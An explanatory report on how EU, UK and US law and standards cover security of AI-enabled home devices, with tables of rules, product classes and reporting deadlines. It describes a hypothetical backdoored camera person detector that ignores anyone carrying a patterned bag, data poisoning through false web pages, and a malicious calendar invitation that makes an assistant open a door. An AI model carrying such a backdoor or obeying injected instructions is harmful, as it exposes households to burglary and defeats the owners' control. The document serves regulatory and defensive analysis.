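When reporting an attack, the family should ask the maker whether it can restore the model and data to a particular date. If it can't, they can reset the learned routine, switch off automatic learning and use a fixed schedule until the maker has checked the account.

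## What laws and standards require of makers

After an attack, a family relies on the maker for much of the repair. The maker's obligations depend on where it sells the device and, in the EU, when. The broadest law is the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), which covers nearly all connected products. The EU's AI Act has stricter rules for a much smaller group of systems, and the UK has a short law on consumer devices. ETSI, a European standards body, publishes voluntary baselines. The US has designed a security label. Matter is an industry standard that lets devices from different makers work together.

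| Rule | Threats covered | Products it binds | Who checks | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | Unauthorised access and tampering; poisoning mostly through general duties | Connected products sold in the EU | The maker or an outside body, then national authorities | Reporting: 11 September 2026. Main duties: 11 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 15 | All three | High-risk AI systems | The maker or an outside body, then national authorities | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain products |
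| UK product security regime | Unauthorised access, mainly through passwords | Most connected consumer devices | Office for Product Safety and Standards | 29 April 2024 |
| ETSI EN 303 645 | Unauthorised access and tampering | None (voluntary) | The maker or a test laboratory | Published in 2020 |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | All three | None (voluntary) | The maker or an assessor it hires | Published in December 2025 |
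| US Cyber Trust Mark | Unauthorised access and tampering | None (voluntary) | Laboratories and label administrators | Still unfinished in April 2026 |
| Matter | Unauthorised access between devices | Products certified for Matter | Connectivity Standards Alliance | Published in 2022 |

### What the Cyber Resilience Act covers

The Act covers a device and any cloud processing that the maker is responsible for and that the device needs for one of its functions. This includes the service that lets a parent unlock the door from work. A language model that the maker rents from another company may not be covered, because the Act excludes cloud services developed outside the maker's responsibility.

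Makers must protect their products against unauthorised access. They must also protect data, commands, programs and settings against changes the user has not authorised. This second requirement covers a model's weights, whether they count as a program or as data. It would also cover the false occupancy record that muted the family's camera alerts.

Poisoning that happens before the product is sold is harder to fit under these requirements. If an attacker publishes false web pages and the maker trains its model on them, nobody has changed anything on the device. The family must then rely on the maker's general duty to assess the risks and provide an appropriate level of security.

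How strictly somebody checks the product depends on its class:

| Product | Class | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat, robot vacuum | Ordinary | The maker |
| Home assistant, smart lock, security camera, router | Important, class I | The maker if it fully applies recognised standards, otherwise an outside body |
| Firewall, intrusion detector | Important, class II | An outside body |
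| Smart meter gateway | Critical | An outside body |

A product's core function determines its class, so a built-in assistant does not by itself put a fridge in class I. If no recognised standard exists for a class I product, its maker must have an outside body assess it. The Act asks EU countries to aim to have enough of these bodies by 11 December 2026. Once products are on sale, national authorities can carry out coordinated checks and may buy devices without revealing who they are.

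The Act generally does not cover free software that nobody makes money from, so it does not protect a hobbyist who downloads a volunteer's compressed model.

### How long updates must last

Under the Cyber Resilience Act, makers must fix vulnerabilities for as long as people can be expected to use the product, and for at least five years unless its expected life is shorter. Security updates must be free and, where applicable, install automatically by default, though users can opt out. Each update must remain available for at least ten years after release. Before they pay, buyers must be able to see the month and year in which support ends.

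The Act also requires makers to provide security updates separately from new features where this is technically feasible. It often won't be feasible for a model, because retraining a person detector to remove a backdoor changes all of its behaviour a little, and the family can't accept the repair without the other changes.

The Act requires makers to keep a list of the software components in each product, covering at least those the product depends on directly. It does not specify whether the list should include models and their training data. If the list omits them, a maker who learns that a supplier's model is bad might not know which cameras contain it.

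Except for reporting, these duties start on 11 December 2027 and do not apply to products already on the market by then unless the maker substantially modifies them. Reporting has been compulsory since September 2026 and also covers older products. A camera sold in December 2026 may therefore never come under the five-year rule, but it must meet older EU rules for radio equipment, which have covered network security and personal data since August 2025.

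### Article 15 of the AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act is the only binding rule in the table that names data poisoning. It requires high-risk AI systems to resist outsiders' attempts to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the provider must have measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on training data. The same applies to "model poisoning", the Act's term for manipulation of pre-trained components, such as a general image model that a camera maker downloads and adapts.

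Few home products are likely to be high-risk. In the example household, the camera's face recognition is the most likely to qualify, since the Act lists systems that identify people at a distance without their active involvement. It is debatable whether this includes a doorbell camera that compares visitors with a family's own library. The thermostat's schedule and the assistant would normally be outside Article 15, although developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must secure those models under a separate duty.

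The EU has also postponed these rules, partly because companies did not yet have the technical standards they needed. They were due to apply to most of the listed high-risk uses from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation took effect on 27 July, according to Cooley, a law firm. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. The earlier date applies to biometric systems, according to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI*.

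A high-risk product that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements also counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act, but only if the maker's declaration demonstrates the level of protection that Article 15 requires. The maker of a high-risk camera would therefore still have to address data poisoning when relying on the Cyber Resilience Act.

### The UK regime and the ETSI baselines

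The UK's Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act requires makers to give each device a unique password or let the user choose one, to publish a way to report security flaws, and to state how long they will provide security updates. Makers can choose a short update period as long as they publish it. The maximum fine is £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

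None of these requirements covers models or training data, and they only partly cover passwords. The law allows customers to choose passwords they already use elsewhere, and the intruders in the Ring case used such passwords.

The three demands come from EN 303 645, ETSI's baseline standard for consumer devices. The standard also covers encrypted communication, deletion of personal data and checks on software integrity, and it recommends secure boot. Applying it well would make model tampering harder, but it has no provisions on where training data comes from.

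ETSI's newer baseline, EN 304 223, covers AI systems from design to the end of their life. It is based on a code of practice that the UK government published in January 2025. Under the standard, developers should record where their training data came from, give customers hashes of model components and repeat security tests after a major update. The standard matches the three threats more closely than any other document in the table, but no law obliges a maker of home devices to follow it.

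### The unfinished US label

The Federal Communications Commission oversees the Cyber Trust Mark, a voluntary label for wireless consumer devices. Its criteria include access control, data protection and software updates, but no test for poisoned data or backdoored models.

The programme has lost two of the organisations that were to run it. CTIA Certification, one of the label administrators, withdrew in August 2025, and UL Solutions, the lead administrator, followed in December, according to the FCC. UL Solutions left after the commission's chairman, Brendan Carr, investigated its connections to China, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Picks ioXt Alliance to Head Cyber Trust Mark Program* (2026). On 13 April 2026 the commission chose the ioXt Alliance as the new lead, but its announcement shows that the programme was still unfinished (FCC, 2026).

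### What Matter secures

When a family adds a Matter lock, the phone or hub confirms that the lock is a certified product by checking a certificate that the maker installed at the factory. The lock then receives a second certificate for that home, which it uses to prove its identity to other devices and set up encrypted connections. The lock also keeps a list of who may give it which commands.

Under Matter, a stranger who got onto the Wi-Fi could not pose as the hub. But if a malicious calendar invitation makes the assistant open the door, Matter treats the command as genuine because it comes from a controller on the lock's list. The factory certificate identifies the product but not the AI model running on it. Matter has included cameras since November 2025, but camera makers still decide how to train the recognition models, protect the cloud accounts and check what an assistant stores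 in memory.

### A backdoored update from a supplier

Suppose the example household lives in the EU. The maker of its camera buys a person detector from a supplier, where a dishonest engineer has trained it to ignore anyone carrying a bag with a certain pattern. The maker adapts the detector, misses the backdoor, signs the update and sends it to every camera. A burglar then carries such a bag to avoid being detected by the household's camera.

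The maker's reporting deadlines run from when it becomes aware of the problem. Under the European Commission's guidance, a maker is aware once an initial assessment gives it a reasonable degree of certainty, according to the law firm Jones Day (2026). Suppose the maker reaches that point at 09:00 on Monday 7 December 2026.

| Who must hear from the maker | Deadline | In this case |
|---|---|---|
| National incident response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency: early warning | 24 hours | Tuesday 8 December, 09:00 |
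| The same two: fuller notification | 72 hours | Thursday 10 December, 09:00 |
| The same two: final report on an exploited vulnerability | 14 days after a fix is available | 28 December, if the fix comes out on the 14th |
| The same two: final report on a severe incident | One month after the fuller notification | 10 January 2027, if the maker sent that notification on 10 December |
| Affected camera owners | No fixed number of hours | As soon as the maker can give useful advice |
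| Data protection authority | 72 hours | Only if there was also a breach of personal data |

The maker sends its security reports through a single online platform, according to ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026). The reports go first to the national incident response team in the country where the maker makes most of its security decisions. That team passes them to the other countries where the product is sold. If the maker is slow to tell its customers, the team can tell them itself.

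The burglary makes the backdoor an actively exploited vulnerability. If the maker had found it before anyone used it, the case would be less clear, but the maker would probably still have to report a severe incident. The definition includes events capable of harming the integrity of important functions, and detecting people is a security camera's main function. The greater danger is that the maker never learns of the backdoor. One missed burglar looks like an ordinary detection error, and the 24-hour reporting period does not start until somebody investigates.

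If the supplier sells its detector in the EU as a separate product, it has the same reporting duties. From December 2027, the camera maker must also take due care when choosing outside components and tell the supplier about any vulnerability it finds in them.

A proposed EU law would extend the deadline for reporting personal data breaches from 72 to 96 hours and limit reports to high-risk breaches, according to Bird & Bird's *Digital Omnibus package*. Member states agreed their position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), but they still have to negotiate with the European Parliament.

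The UK's product security regime would not require the maker to report the backdoor, and data protection law would require a report only if there had been a personal data breach.

### What the household can claim

The family's simplest claim is against the seller. EU sales law makes sellers responsible for faults in smart goods, including missing security updates, normally for at least two years. The family can ask for a repair or replacement, and for a price reduction or refund if that fails. Supplying a clean detector would count as a repair, but it would not compensate the family for what the burglar took.

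To get compensation, the family would have to turn to the maker. The EU's new product liability rules expressly cover software, and the injured person does not have to prove that the maker was careless. However, they apply only to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, so this camera comes under the 1985 rules, where it is less clear whether software is covered. Both sets of rules cover injury and damage to property, but the theft of jewellery may not count as either. The family would also have to show that the backdoor caused its loss, and it could hardly do that without the maker's records.

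From December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act will require makers to correct, withdraw or recall products that do not comply, and consumer organisations will be able to bring collective actions. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but they do not compensate affected families.

### Does AI need security rules of its own?

Christine Lai and Jonathan Spring of CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, argued in 2023 that AI is a kind of software and that makers should apply the same secure design practices to it as to other software. The DJI vacuum fault supports their argument, since an ordinary security rule is enough to forbid it.

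Businesses also complain about overlapping laws. The trade association DIGITALEUROPE (2026) wants a single entry point for incident reports under the Cyber Resilience Act, the AI Act and several other laws. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding and that this year's amendments mainly gave more time. Raposo criticises the whole Act, so the paper supports Lai and Spring only indirectly.

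The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology justified its code of practice by citing risks that set AI apart from other software, including data poisoning and indirect prompt injection. ETSI based its standard EN 304 223 on the same reasoning.

The Cyber Resilience Act may not stop a maker from selling a camera with a backdoor in an AI model that came from a supplier. The Act bans the sale of products with known exploitable vulnerabilities, but a maker that has never looked for a backdoor doesn't know about it. The Act also requires effective and regular security tests without specifying which, so a maker could test the camera's passwords, encryption and updates thoroughly and never examine the model.

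Article 15 would at least require the maker of a high-risk camera to consider poisoning. The maker could still miss the backdoor, because the available tests often fail. The article also doesn't cover most home devices.

The EU could narrow the gap without a new law by writing AI tests into the technical standards for assistants and cameras. Makers of class I products must apply those standards in full to avoid an outside assessment. A standard that required them to record each model's origin and test it for backdoors after every major update would cover far more homes than Article 15 does.
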